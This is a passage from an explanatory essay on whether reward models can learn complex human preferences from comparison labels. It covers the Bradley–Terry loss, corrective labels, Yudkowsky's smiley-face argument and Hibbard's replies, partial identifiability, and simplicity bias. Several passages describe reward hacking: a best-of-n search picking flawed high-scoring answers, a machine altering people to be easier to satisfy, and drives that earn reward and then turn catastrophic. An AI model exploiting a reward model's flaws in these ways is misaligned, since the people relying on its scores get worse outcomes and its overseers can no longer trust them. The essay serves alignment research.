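# Whether reward models can learn complex human preferences from corrective labels

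## What a reward model is and what a corrective label tells it

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of an AI system. It takes in a prompt (a user's question or instruction) and one response, and outputs a single number, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers train it on human judgements and then use it in place of those judgements to train a language model, because people cannot grade every answer the language model writes during training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its origin to problems that are hard to specify. Most people recognise a helpful answer when they see one but could not write down the rule they apply. If that rule is complex, the reward model has to learn the complexity, because the later stages of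 training rely on its score.

Researchers at the AI company OpenAI developed the usual method for training language models with a reward model on two narrow tasks, continuing a text in a given style and summarising. They later applied it to instructions of all kinds in InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3, an existing language model, on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair gives one comparison label, a person's statement that one of two outputs is better. The reward model learned from these labels. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the policy,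 the AI system being trained, so that its answers earned higher scores, without any further labelling by people. A penalty kept the policy near its starting point to guard against overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

Most reward models start from a language model that has been pretrained on large amounts of text. Engineers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small scoring layer, which turns the network's internal representation of the text into one number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, puts a single linear layer on a network of 72 billion parameters, and got the best results from a single pass over the human preference pairs. *OR Else* (2026) freezes a network of one billion parameters and trains only a scoring part of about one million, on 8,000 pairs. In both designs, the reward model learned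 most of the features it can detect in a text during pretraining. The finished model can provide the reward in reinforcement learning or pick the best of several candidate answers to a prompt.

### The formula and one worked label

Comparison labels contain no scores, so training needs a bridge from "A is better than B" to numbers. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that the probability of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes:

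P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own.

Training then adjusts the network to make the labels it has seen as probable as possible, which amounts to lowering the average of this quantity, the loss:

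loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The slope of the loss determines how strongly one label pushes the model to widen the gap. Its size is 1 − σ(gap), which is one minus the probability the model had given to the labeller's choice.

Suppose someone asks who was president of the United States in 2006. The reward model scores a long answer with a brief biography at 2.0 and a one-sentence answer at 1.0. The gap of 1.0 means the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer the long answer. If the labeller does, the loss is 0.31 and the push to widen the gap is 0.27. If the labeller prefers the short answer, the loss is 1.31 and the push to narrow the gap is 0.73. The table shows two other gaps.

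| Lead of the long answer | Labeller prefers | Probability the model gave to that | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | either | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | long | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | short | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 3.0 | long | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3.0 | short | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A label that contradicts the model moves it more than a label that confirms it, by a factor of 2.7 at a score gap of 1 and 20 at a gap of 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same weighting but imprecisely describes it as largest when the two scores are similar. The weight is 0.50 when the scores are equal and rises towards 1 as the model becomes more confident in the wrong order.

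The larger push does not guarantee that the model learns the correction. For example, a reward model that can detect only length might score the longer answer 1.0 higher in each of 100 labelled pairs. If labellers choose the longer answer in 73 pairs and the shorter one in 27, the confirming labels push the gap up with a total of 73 × 0.27 and the contradicting labels push it down with a total of 27 × 0.73. These pushes cancel, so the gap stops changing and the model stays wrong on all 27 pairs. To get them right, it would have to detect another feature that distinguishes them, and the size of the push does not affect whether such a feature is available.

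### Corrective labels

A corrective label is one that a person gives on a case the current model gets wrong, to change the model's judgement of that case. The choice of the short answer above is an example. The loss is computed the same way for corrective labels as for any others, and the same label would be confirming for a model that already ranked the short answer first.

The term "corrective label" comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that a learner trained only on the expert's runs may, after its first mistake, meet situations that the expert never demonstrated. In their algorithm, DAgger, the expert labels the situations that the learner gets into. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2020) taught a robot arm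 to pick up small objects in *Grasping with Chopsticks*, and they call the labels that such methods collect corrective labels. For control tasks, *CCIL* (2023) defines an action as corrective if it takes the machine from where it has strayed to within a small distance of a state covered by the expert's data.

A corrective label contains more information in robotics than it does in reward modelling. In imitation learning, the expert supplies the right action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert as answering two questions: whether they agree with what the learner did and, if not, what it should have done. A labeller comparing two answers addresses something close to the first question but not the second. The labeller who picks the one-sentence answer has not written the ideal answer or identified the part that spoiled the long one, and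 both answers may be poor.

A single comparison provides little information. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses the fact that it provides at most one bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. This limit applies to the average, and a surprising answer can provide more. If the model's 73% is an accurate forecast, a labeller who agrees supplies 0.45 bits and one who reverses the order supplies 1.89, for an average of 0.84. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) predicts that each comparison will provide less information as learning continues, so it recommends choosing comparisons by how much information they will provide.

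Because each comparison gives at most one bit of information, more complex preferences need more labels. Ten comparisons can tell apart at most 1,024 candidate rules. For n objects placed in a space of d dimensions, *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* counts on the order of n^(2d) possible rankings, so the number of comparisons needed to find the right one grows at least in proportion to d, even if the labellers never err. Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. A network that already represents the difference between a factual lookup and a request for advice needs far fewer labels to use that distinction than a network that must learn it from the labels.

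A label also omits the labeller's reasons. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, observe that people weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, while the model receives only the final judgement. They suggest that a model may then learn superficial patterns, such as favouring longer or more polite responses.

### What makes a preference complex

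A preference is complex when it depends on many features at once, the same feature can make an answer better or worse depending on the conditions, and rare exceptions override the usual pattern.

The choice between a long answer and a short one shows how a preference can have many conditions and exceptions. Lambert compares two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence of advice, and the other is a structured page with steps for tonight, daily habits and a note on when to see a clinician. Many readers would prefer the page, but for the question about the president in 2006, most of a page would be padding. Whether a longer answer is better also depends on whether the extra text repeats itself, whether the user is a beginner and whether the user asked for brevity. Even someone who asks for a plain yes or no on whether two medicines can be taken together may still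 need the longer answer if the extra sentences contain a warning.

Part of the score r is length multiplied by a weight that depends on the prompt. The weight is positive for the sleep question, negative for the president question, and positive for the medicines question despite the request for brevity. A reward model with one fixed positive weight would do well on any set of labels in which longer answers mostly win, but it would fail on prompts that need a negative weight, which are the cases that make the preference complex.

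### Three limits

A reward model may fail on such cases because it can't represent the preference, because it doesn't learn the preference from the labels it is given, or because the labellers can't judge the cases well. An accuracy figure alone isn't enough to tell which. The reward model in *OR Else* ordered only 60–61% of its training pairs correctly. The frozen network may not have represented the distinctions needed, the scoring part may have needed different training, or the labels may have contradicted one another.

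Some preferences do not fit into a single score. If A leads B by 1.0 and B leads C by 1.0, then A must lead C by 2.0, and the formula predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. No set of scores can match a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because the three gaps must add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of the Bradley–Terry model, along with its lack of ties, its failure to account for which other answers were on offer, and its compression of qualities such as safety and helpfulness into one number. The objection about ties is limited, because equal scores do predict an even split, though the formula has no outcome for the verdict "equally good". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation, and one can use it without believing that human values are a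 single quantity.

A single score can still reflect a preference with conditions and exceptions, such as the one about length. The network takes the prompt as input along with the answer, so it can in principle score a long answer high for the sleep question and low for the question about the president.

Trained networks tend to fit simple rules before or instead of complicated ones. This simplicity bias favours shortcuts, which are simple features, such as length, that go with the labels in the training data but aren't what people want. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested for this on two collections of human preferences. For each collection they trained the same one-billion-parameter network on 25 random subsets, with every pair present in 20 of them and absent from the other five, and compared the predictions for a pair when the network had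 and had not trained on it. On unseen pairs the models relied too heavily on crude cues such as length and compliance with the request. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models trained in this way cannot yet judge quality where it depends on context. The models also memorised many easy pairs, where the human preference was strong. The researchers attribute this to the loss, which a model can keep lowering by widening the gap between the scores of a pair it already ranks correctly. A smaller run with a larger network from the same family led to the same conclusions, but the largest reward models remain untested.

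Disagreement among labellers limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. In the InstructGPT project, two labellers from the training group agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training set 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The limit on accuracy can be higher than the agreement rate. If every labeller independently picked the better answer with the same probability, 73% agreement would imply that each was right about 84% of the time, and a model that always picked the better answer would match about 84% of the labels.

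Labellers who agree can also be wrong, because they may share a blind spot. And labels don't always express the intended preference, which is what the people who give or commission them want the reward model to track. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers judge responses to prompts that other people had written, so the labellers had to guess what the user wanted. The team put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in the final evaluation it told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because these were what it really cared about.

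## Why labelled examples leave the intended category open

Even correct labels that all the labellers agreed on would cover only some of the cases a reward model has to judge. In the rest, the model applies whatever rule it has learned, and many different rules can fit the same labels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a well-known version of this argument in *Magical Categories* (2008). The paper criticised a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard wanted to train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the recogniser into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when they were unhappy. The recogniser would serve as a reward model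 that judged people's expressions instead of text.

### Smiles and molecular smiley faces

Yudkowsky imagines a machine that learns from 11 labelled examples. Three smiles are positive, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car are negative. Once it has become far more capable, the machine meets 11 unlabelled items: one smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories (machines that build objects from molecules) and two molecular smiley faces. Hibbard would want it to pick out only the smile. A machine that had learned to detect the shape of a smile would also pick out the smiley faces. Both results fit all 11 labels, and so do 2,046 others, since there are 2^11 = 2,048 ways to include or exclude 11 unlabelled items.

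The table shows how four simple rules would sort the new items, assuming that nothing in the cats, the boat or the car looks like a smile.

| Rule | Agrees with the 11 labels | New human smile | Molecular smiley face |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is smiling | yes | in | out |
| Contains a smile-shaped pattern | yes | in | in |
| Is one of the three labelled smiles | yes | out | out |
| Contains a human face | no | in | out |

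The frowns rule out "contains a human face". An earlier version of the example, which Hibbard (2006) quotes in an email to the SL4 mailing list, had dogs, cats, boats and a car as negatives but no frowns, so that rule would have survived. The choice of negative examples therefore matters as much as their number. Someone who noticed the remaining problem could add a corrective label by marking a molecular smiley face as a negative example. This would rule out "contains a smile-shaped pattern" but not "contains a smile-shaped pattern wider than a centimetre", which a life-size mannequin would satisfy. In an earlier message to the same list, Hibbard (2003) quotes Yudkowsky's objection that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy a machine trained on facial expressions.

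Yudkowsky also offers an explanation of why the smiley faces seem so obviously wrong. Someone classifying artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but would not accept a painted smile as evidence that a machine had made anyone happy. The boundary of "smile" depends on the purpose of the classification, and that purpose comes from the person's values, which the pictures do not contain. Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate how complicated the category is because they draw its boundary without noticing the values they use.

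Some category boundaries depend on values that none of the training cases involved. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. He imagines a machine that has learned "living" and "dead" from pictures of people in ancient Greece. Nobody there was breathing on life support with most of the brain gone, so the people labelling the pictures would never have had to decide whether such a patient counts as alive in the sense that makes killing her murder. The machine therefore cannot learn from the labels the considerations that divide people over her case. This problem goes further than the one with the smiley faces, where people already know the right answer but have not given it. In the Schiavo case they would have to work the answer out, and they might disagree. The claim assumes, however,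 that the machine learns only from those pictures. A learner that had also read centuries of argument about personhood, consent and medical care would have relevant evidence, though it might not settle the case.

Reward models trained on text face the same kind of problem. Suppose labellers compare answers to thousands of medical questions and prefer the shorter answer whenever the user asks for a plain yes or no. These labels fit the rule "prefer the short answer when the user asks for brevity". They also fit "prefer the short answer when the user asks for brevity, unless the longer one contains a warning the user needs". The two rules disagree when a user asks for a yes or no about two medicines that are dangerous together and only the longer answer includes the warning, but no label in the set covers such a case.

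### The story of the tanks

To show how such a mistake could go unnoticed, the essay retells a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of forest without tanks. The network then correctly classifies all of another 100 photographs they had held back, but in the Pentagon's tests it does no better than chance. The tank photographs had all come from cloudy days and the empty forest from sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect the weather.

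The story, which Yudkowsky calls a parable that "might or might not be fact", probably did not happen. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, along with two related anecdotes from the 1960s. The versions disagree about whether the network detected the weather, the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film. The page concludes that the story is "definitely not real as usually told". It traces the likely origin to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised at a 1960s conference about early work on neural networks, where the researchers had in fact built their training set in a way that avoided the problem. In a similar, better-documented story, a network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, but the researchers had made the network bad on purpose to test whether people would notice.

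The point holds whether or not the story is true. Testing a model on held-back examples shows whether it has memorised its training cases, but doesn't reveal a shortcut that works equally well on those examples. The weather is such a shortcut when all 200 photographs come from the same two days. Length is another, for a reward model, if longer answers win as often in the held-back pairs as in training. Only cases where the shortcut and the intended preference lead to different judgements can reveal that the model is using the shortcut.

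### Hibbard's answer

Hibbard thought the example was absurd. In June 2006, when he read a draft of an earlier work in which Yudkowsky used it, he told Yudkowsky not to assume "such a poor implementation" that the machine would fail at distinctions any person finds trivial. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the scenario contradicts itself because it requires a machine intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy, yet too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He added that even simple neural networks could learn the difference.

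Yudkowsky replies that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. A program can tell any two different photographs apart by comparing their pixels, but even perfect skill at spotting differences doesn't determine whether both belong in the category "smile". A highly intelligent machine would be able to distinguish a molecular smiley face from a human face, but could still classify both as positive if its learned rule was about shape.

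Hibbard accepted this distinction and gave a better answer. He wrote that people agree closely on most classifications, and that this agreement lets them understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications would learn to classify as they do, except in ambiguous cases where people disagree. He also withdrew the idea of fixing the recogniser permanently, because people may change and the machine should keep learning what they are and how they express emotion.

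Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, agreed in a comment beneath the essay that rewarding a machine for happy faces was a bad idea, because the goal is too shallow. But he argued that intelligence consists largely in forming deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would not fill the world with happy faces merely because it had confused them with happy people. Yudkowsky replied that no single abstraction is the deep one. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and a good that people trade, and a learner could understand all three categories perfectly without knowing which one a set of labelled apples was meant to illustrate.

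Hibbard's revision helps if people remain available and the machine asks them about unfamiliar things and treats their answers as final. Someone will then see the first molecular smiley face and reject it, which is how corrective labels should work. If the machine only predicts what people would say about an object none of them has seen, its prediction again depends on a rule learned from a finite set of cases. Yudkowsky raises a different objection to an intermediate version of the proposal, in which expressions of human agreement teach the machine what happiness is. He expects such a machine to manufacture things that are easy to produce and fit its own concept of a person agreeing.

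Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, concedes a different kind of mistake. He writes that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejects the smiley-face argument, but calls it moot in light of the real error. Such a machine can fail even if it has learned the category perfectly, because it can change the people it is judging. Yudkowsky had described a cruder case of the same failure, in which a machine that recognised every human smile correctly could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

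### Counting the categories

Labelled examples fit many categories, and when few attributes describe each object, we can count the possible categories exactly. Suppose objects are described by 10 attributes, each of which an object either has or lacks. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible objects. A category is any set of these objects, so there are 2^1024 categories, a number with 309 digits. LessWrong's *Superexponential Conceptspace* generalizes this to n attributes, which make 2^n objects and 2^(2^n) categories.

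Each label on a new object eliminates exactly half of the remaining categories, those inconsistent with the label. After labels on 100 different objects, 2^924 categories remain, a number with 279 digits. Labelling the same object again eliminates no more categories.

For each of the 924 unlabelled objects, exactly half the surviving categories include the object and half exclude it, which matters more than how many categories survive. The split is even because every surviving category that includes the object has a counterpart that differs only in leaving it out. A learner that gave every category equal weight would therefore put the probability that an unlabelled object belongs at 50%, however many other labels it had seen. It would need all 1,024 labels to know the whole category. Yudkowsky's own example uses black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, of which there are 2^65536, far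 more than anyone could label.

This proves that labels alone never determine how to classify an unlabelled case. A learner may still classify it well, because real learners do not give every category equal weight. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

A suitable bias can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Suppose the learner considers only rules that consist of a list of requirements, such as "has attribute 2 and lacks attribute 7". Given one object in the category, it can find the rule with ten more labels by changing each of the object's ten attributes in turn, leaving the other nine as they were, and getting a label for the result. If the changed object is still in the category, that attribute does not matter. Otherwise, the attribute is on the list. The learner can then classify all 1,024 possible objects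 from eleven labels, whereas a learner without a bias needs a label for every object.

Suppose the intended category follows such a list but has one exception, an object that meets all the requirements and still does not belong. If the exception is not among the eleven labelled objects, the labels give no evidence of it, and the learner classifies it wrongly. A learner that allows for one exception can get it right, but it may need labels for nearly every object that meets the requirements before it finds the exception. With two requirements there are 256 such objects, and each label for an ordinary one rules out only that object as the exception. If someone already knows where the exception is, a single corrective label is enough. The value of corrective labels therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can find the cases that need them.

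### The objection about inductive bias

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who comments online as TurnTrout, objected in 2024 that Yudkowsky had relied on counting possible categories and had been too pessimistic about inductive bias. Neural networks do generalise from examples to new cases, even though an astronomical number of categories fit those examples. Turner also asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces, and it rejected them.

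The charge is only half right as a description of the essay. Yudkowsky explicitly says that supervised learning is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias, and that the category a machine picks depends on how it learns. He uses the count to show that something other than the data must determine the choice. Turner's objection is stronger against the next step, the inference that the learner's bias will probably not match ours. The count doesn't support that inference, because it would be the same however closely the learner's bias matched ours.

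There is also a reason to expect some match. How simple a rule is depends on what the learner already has to work with. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces x. The extra length needed to describe a category c, for a learner that already has a body of data d, is roughly

K(c given d) = K(c and d together) − K(d)

A program that classifies smiles by the happiness of the person smiling would be very long if it had to start from pixels. But a learner that must also predict photographs, novels and conversations needs concepts such as "person" and "happy". Given those concepts, "the face of a happy person" is a short description, perhaps shorter than any rule about curves in the image. Pretraining gives a reward model a great deal of such data. It is an empirical question whether this makes the intended rule the simplest one in practice, and experiments on simplicity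 bias address it more directly than arguments about program length do.

One prediction in the essay now looks wrong. Yudkowsky mocks the idea of a chess program that simply runs a neural network over winning and losing games, as if it could learn the category "winning" from examples. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now evaluates positions with a neural network trained on examples. Chess is an unusually favourable case, though, because its rules define winning exactly, whereas nobody has such a definition of a good answer to a medical question. Using those rules, a computer can play any number of games and label them without error.

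### What unlimited comparisons would settle

Reward models learn from comparisons, which, unlike in-or-out labels, carry over to some unlabelled cases. Because the model gives each answer a single score, labels that put A above B and B above C also put A above C. The assumption of a single score is itself an inductive bias, and it doesn't help place an answer D that appears in no comparison. The labels would fit equally well if D came first, last, between A and B, or between B and C.

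One can also ask what would remain open if the supply of labels were unlimited. Suppose that people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes, and that a fraction p of the labels prefer A to B. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between the scores:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A chain of comparisons that connects all the answers to a prompt fixes the gap between every pair, including pairs that were never compared, because gaps along a chain add up. If the answers fall into two groups with no comparison between them, the gaps within each group are fixed, but one whole group can move up or down relative to the other without contradicting any label.

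Labellers normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the answers to each prompt form a separate group. A reward model could add 5 to every answer to the question about sleep and nothing to the answers about the president, and it would still predict every comparison correctly. This does no harm when the score is only used to choose among answers to one prompt. It matters if a developer discards every training example that scores below 3, because the threshold would set a different standard for each prompt.

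Labels reveal less when labellers all agree. If everyone prefers A to B, then p is 1 and the formula gives no finite gap. The labels fix only the order of the answers, and any set of scores with that order fits. Suppose a language model is unsure of a fact. It can give a cautious answer, or it can guess, with an even chance of giving the best possible answer or the worst. One reward model scores the worst, cautious and best answers at 0, 3 and 4, and another scores them at 0, 1 and 4. Guessing averages 2 under both, so the first reward model favours caution and the second favours guessing. Unanimous comparisons between finished answers can't distinguish the two reward models, however many are collected, but labellers could distinguish them by comparing the cautious answer with the gamble itself.

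Joar Skalse and co-authors, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), study this problem for several kinds of data, including comparisons and expert demonstrations. They call a reward function partially identifiable if even unlimited data would leave several candidates. They also ask which of the remaining differences would affect a policy trained on the reward. Adding a constant usually would not, but scoring the cautious answer 3 rather than 1 could. These results describe the best case, in which the data cover everything that matters. If no labeller ever compared a molecular smiley face with anything, two reward functions can agree on every comparison made and still differ by any amount on the smiley face.

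### The dispute that language models reopened

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what users meant rather than what they literally wrote. Later that year, Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, argued that MIRI's researchers should take this as evidence that they had overestimated the difficulty of one part of the alignment problem, which is writing down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. He argued that GPT-4 nearly provided such a function, because anyone could describe an outcome and ask whether it was good. He did not claim that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them.

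Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He saw the difficulty as getting the machine to pursue a particular set of values. He thought the complexity of human values made this harder because a complicated target has to end up in the machine's preferences intact. His colleague Rob Bensinger said that GPT-4 would be a reason for much more optimism only if someone showed a specific way to use its understanding to solve part of the alignment problem.

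Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote that the hard part of getting the function itself right is finding concepts that remain good when a powerful system pursues them as far as it can, rather than knowing that one should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. In his view, small flaws in a language model's picture of how people reason could lead to large differences in the outcome. Barnett asked him to name a kind of moral judgement that people could make but models would be unable to make by 2028. Soares offered a test he called only loosely relevant. He expected that a model trained on data up to 1990 would not independently propose pointing a superintelligent machine at the conclusions people would reach on reflection, instead of at a list of their values.

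Part of the dispute is about what MIRI's researchers said in the past, and *Magical Categories* supports both sides. The essay describes the real problem as communicating the borders of a category such as "good", which no set of training data can fully mark out. That is close to the difficulty that Barnett says has shrunk. But the essay adds that people have not yet imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to argue about them. A function as good as an average person's judgement would not settle those cases.

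For reward models, the dispute becomes clearer if one separates knowing a category, eliciting it with labels, and having it hold under strong optimisation.

Here, a network "knows" a category if its internal representations distinguish cases that belong to it from cases that don't. Neither side now disputes that large language models do this to a considerable degree for common-sense moral judgements. Hibbard expected that a capable machine could make the distinctions people find trivial, and that expectation has held up well.

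Eliciting the category means making the score depend on the intended distinction rather than on another one the network also represents. Asking in words and training on labels are two ways to do this, and they can give different results. Turner asked about molecular smiley faces in words. Had he trained a scoring layer on three smiles and eight other pictures, the layer could have used the network's knowledge of the difference, but nothing in the labels would have made it do so. A network with a rich understanding of people also has a rich understanding of length, politeness and what labellers tend to approve of. Any of these can fit the labels, and what labellers approve of may fit better than the intended preference when the labels contain systematic mistakes. Barnett's evidence is therefore mostly about what networks know and what can be elicited in words. It makes success with comparison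 labels more likely but doesn't show that any particular set of labels is enough.

The third requirement concerns what happens when another system searches for high scores. A reward model can be right about nearly every answer that people or models usually write and still fail under such a search. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but, because of a flaw in the reward model, scores higher than any good answer. A system that writes n answers independently and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick one of these bad answers whenever it has written at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n.

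| Answers written | Chance that the chosen answer is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The reward model is the same in every row, and a test on random answers would show the same accuracy each time. The example is a worst case, since a bad answer that scored only slightly too high would often lose to a good one. It still shows why agreement with people on ordinary questions, Barnett's main evidence, cannot answer Soares's objection. It also shows that the force of that objection depends on how hard the system searches and whether people can inspect and correct the winning answers along the way.

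The two sides have continued to disagree in later statements. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good conduct generalises as a person's would. He adds that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it, which would help humans supervise more capable systems. Yudkowsky and Soares restated the pessimistic case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* summarises it, training produces a messy mix of strange drives that happen to earn high reward, and these lead to catastrophe once the system is more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. The same piece accepts that the worry is substantial but considers it less serious than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems of intermediate ability that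 could help with safety research.

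## Which rules a network learns first

When many rules fit the same labels, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. The best-studied part of that bias is simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple rules. "Simple" has no single definition, and researchers have measured it by whether one straight boundary separates two categories, by how quickly a function's output changes with its input, and by how short a description of the rule can be. Most of the evidence comes from small networks that started from random weights. A reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, and pretraining changes which rules are simple for it.

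### The early experiments

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tracked this process on several yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a small photograph came from the first five or the last five of ten classes. They compared the network with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values and checks whether the total passes a threshold. In the first phase of training, the linear classifier accounted for almost all of the network's performance. When the network first matched the linear classifier's performance on the photograph task, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's performance, whereas an arbitrary classifier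 of equal accuracy would have accounted for 31%. The network later learned more complicated distinctions, but it kept the simple one even after fitting every training example.

Networks also learn simple functions first when researchers define simplicity by frequency, meaning how rapidly a function rises and falls as its input changes. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce the sum of ten sine waves, ranging from 5 to 50 cycles. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. For functions of one variable, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time that grows with the square of the frequency, so a wave with 50 cycles would take 100 times as long as one with 5. Fridovich-Keil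 (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found the same bias in modern image networks. A preference with exceptions loosely resembles a fast wave, because two nearly identical cases may need very different scores.

Even before training, a network can be more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, and the researchers checked that the network could express almost all of them. They then set its weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function it computed each time. Some functions came up repeatedly, although even one repeat would have been extremely unlikely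 if all functions were equally probable. All the frequent functions were simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten their tables of outputs. The researchers estimated from a curve fitted to the results that the probabilities of the most and least likely functions differ by 39 orders of magnitude.

Valle Pérez and colleagues think the bias comes mainly from how weights map onto functions, and only secondarily from SGD. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work on both sides of this question. The training method makes some difference. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer method that learns different features at more even rates. The task was to recognise digits in pictures that also contained a pixel giving away the answer. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because its bias favoured the more prominent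 digit, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because SGD's bias then favoured the pixel. So weakening the bias helps only when the simplest available feature is the wrong one.

### A complex feature that the network ignores

In these experiments, networks learned the simple rule first and complicated ones later. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network may never learn the complicated ones. They built artificial data in which each feature alone was enough to classify every example. A single threshold on the simple feature separated positive from negative examples. Along each complex feature, positive and negative examples alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed several thresholds.

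The researchers tested which features a trained network used by shuffling each feature's values among the examples. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the one simple feature, but the predictions didn't change when they shuffled all 249 complex features at once. They found a similar result with pictures that had a handwritten digit above a photograph, where a zero was always above a car and a one was always above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify 95.4% of the photographs correctly when it had only the photographs to learn from.

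Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less reliable, so that it could correctly classify only 95% of the examples, while each complex feature could still classify all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone. They were right on about 95% of new examples, but on 98% to nearly 100% of their training examples. They must have fitted most of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong without learning the rule behind them, presumably by memorising them. A reward model may therefore fit all its corrective labels without learning why they were correct.

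Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers built these artificial data sets, in which the features are obvious, because they lacked a general definition of a feature. The paper supplies a definition and establishes simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. There is no agreed way to count the thresholds in a preference such as "answers the question the user meant to ask".

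### The length example

The loss used to train reward models is enough to produce the same ordering. Suppose a reward model uses two features of each answer, its length and an intended feature that measures what labellers actually want. For every labelled pair, take the value for the chosen answer minus the value for the rejected one. The difference in length is +1 in 90% of pairs and −1 in the other 10%. The difference in the intended feature is always positive, so it agrees with every label, but the network represents it weakly and the difference is only 0.1. The gap between the two scores is

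gap = w_L × (difference in length) + w_I × (difference in the intended feature)

where w_L and w_I are the weights that training adjusts. With both weights at zero, the model gives each label a probability of 0.5, and each pair pushes with a strength of 0.5. The average push on the length weight is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.40. The average push on the intended weight is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, although that feature is right every time.

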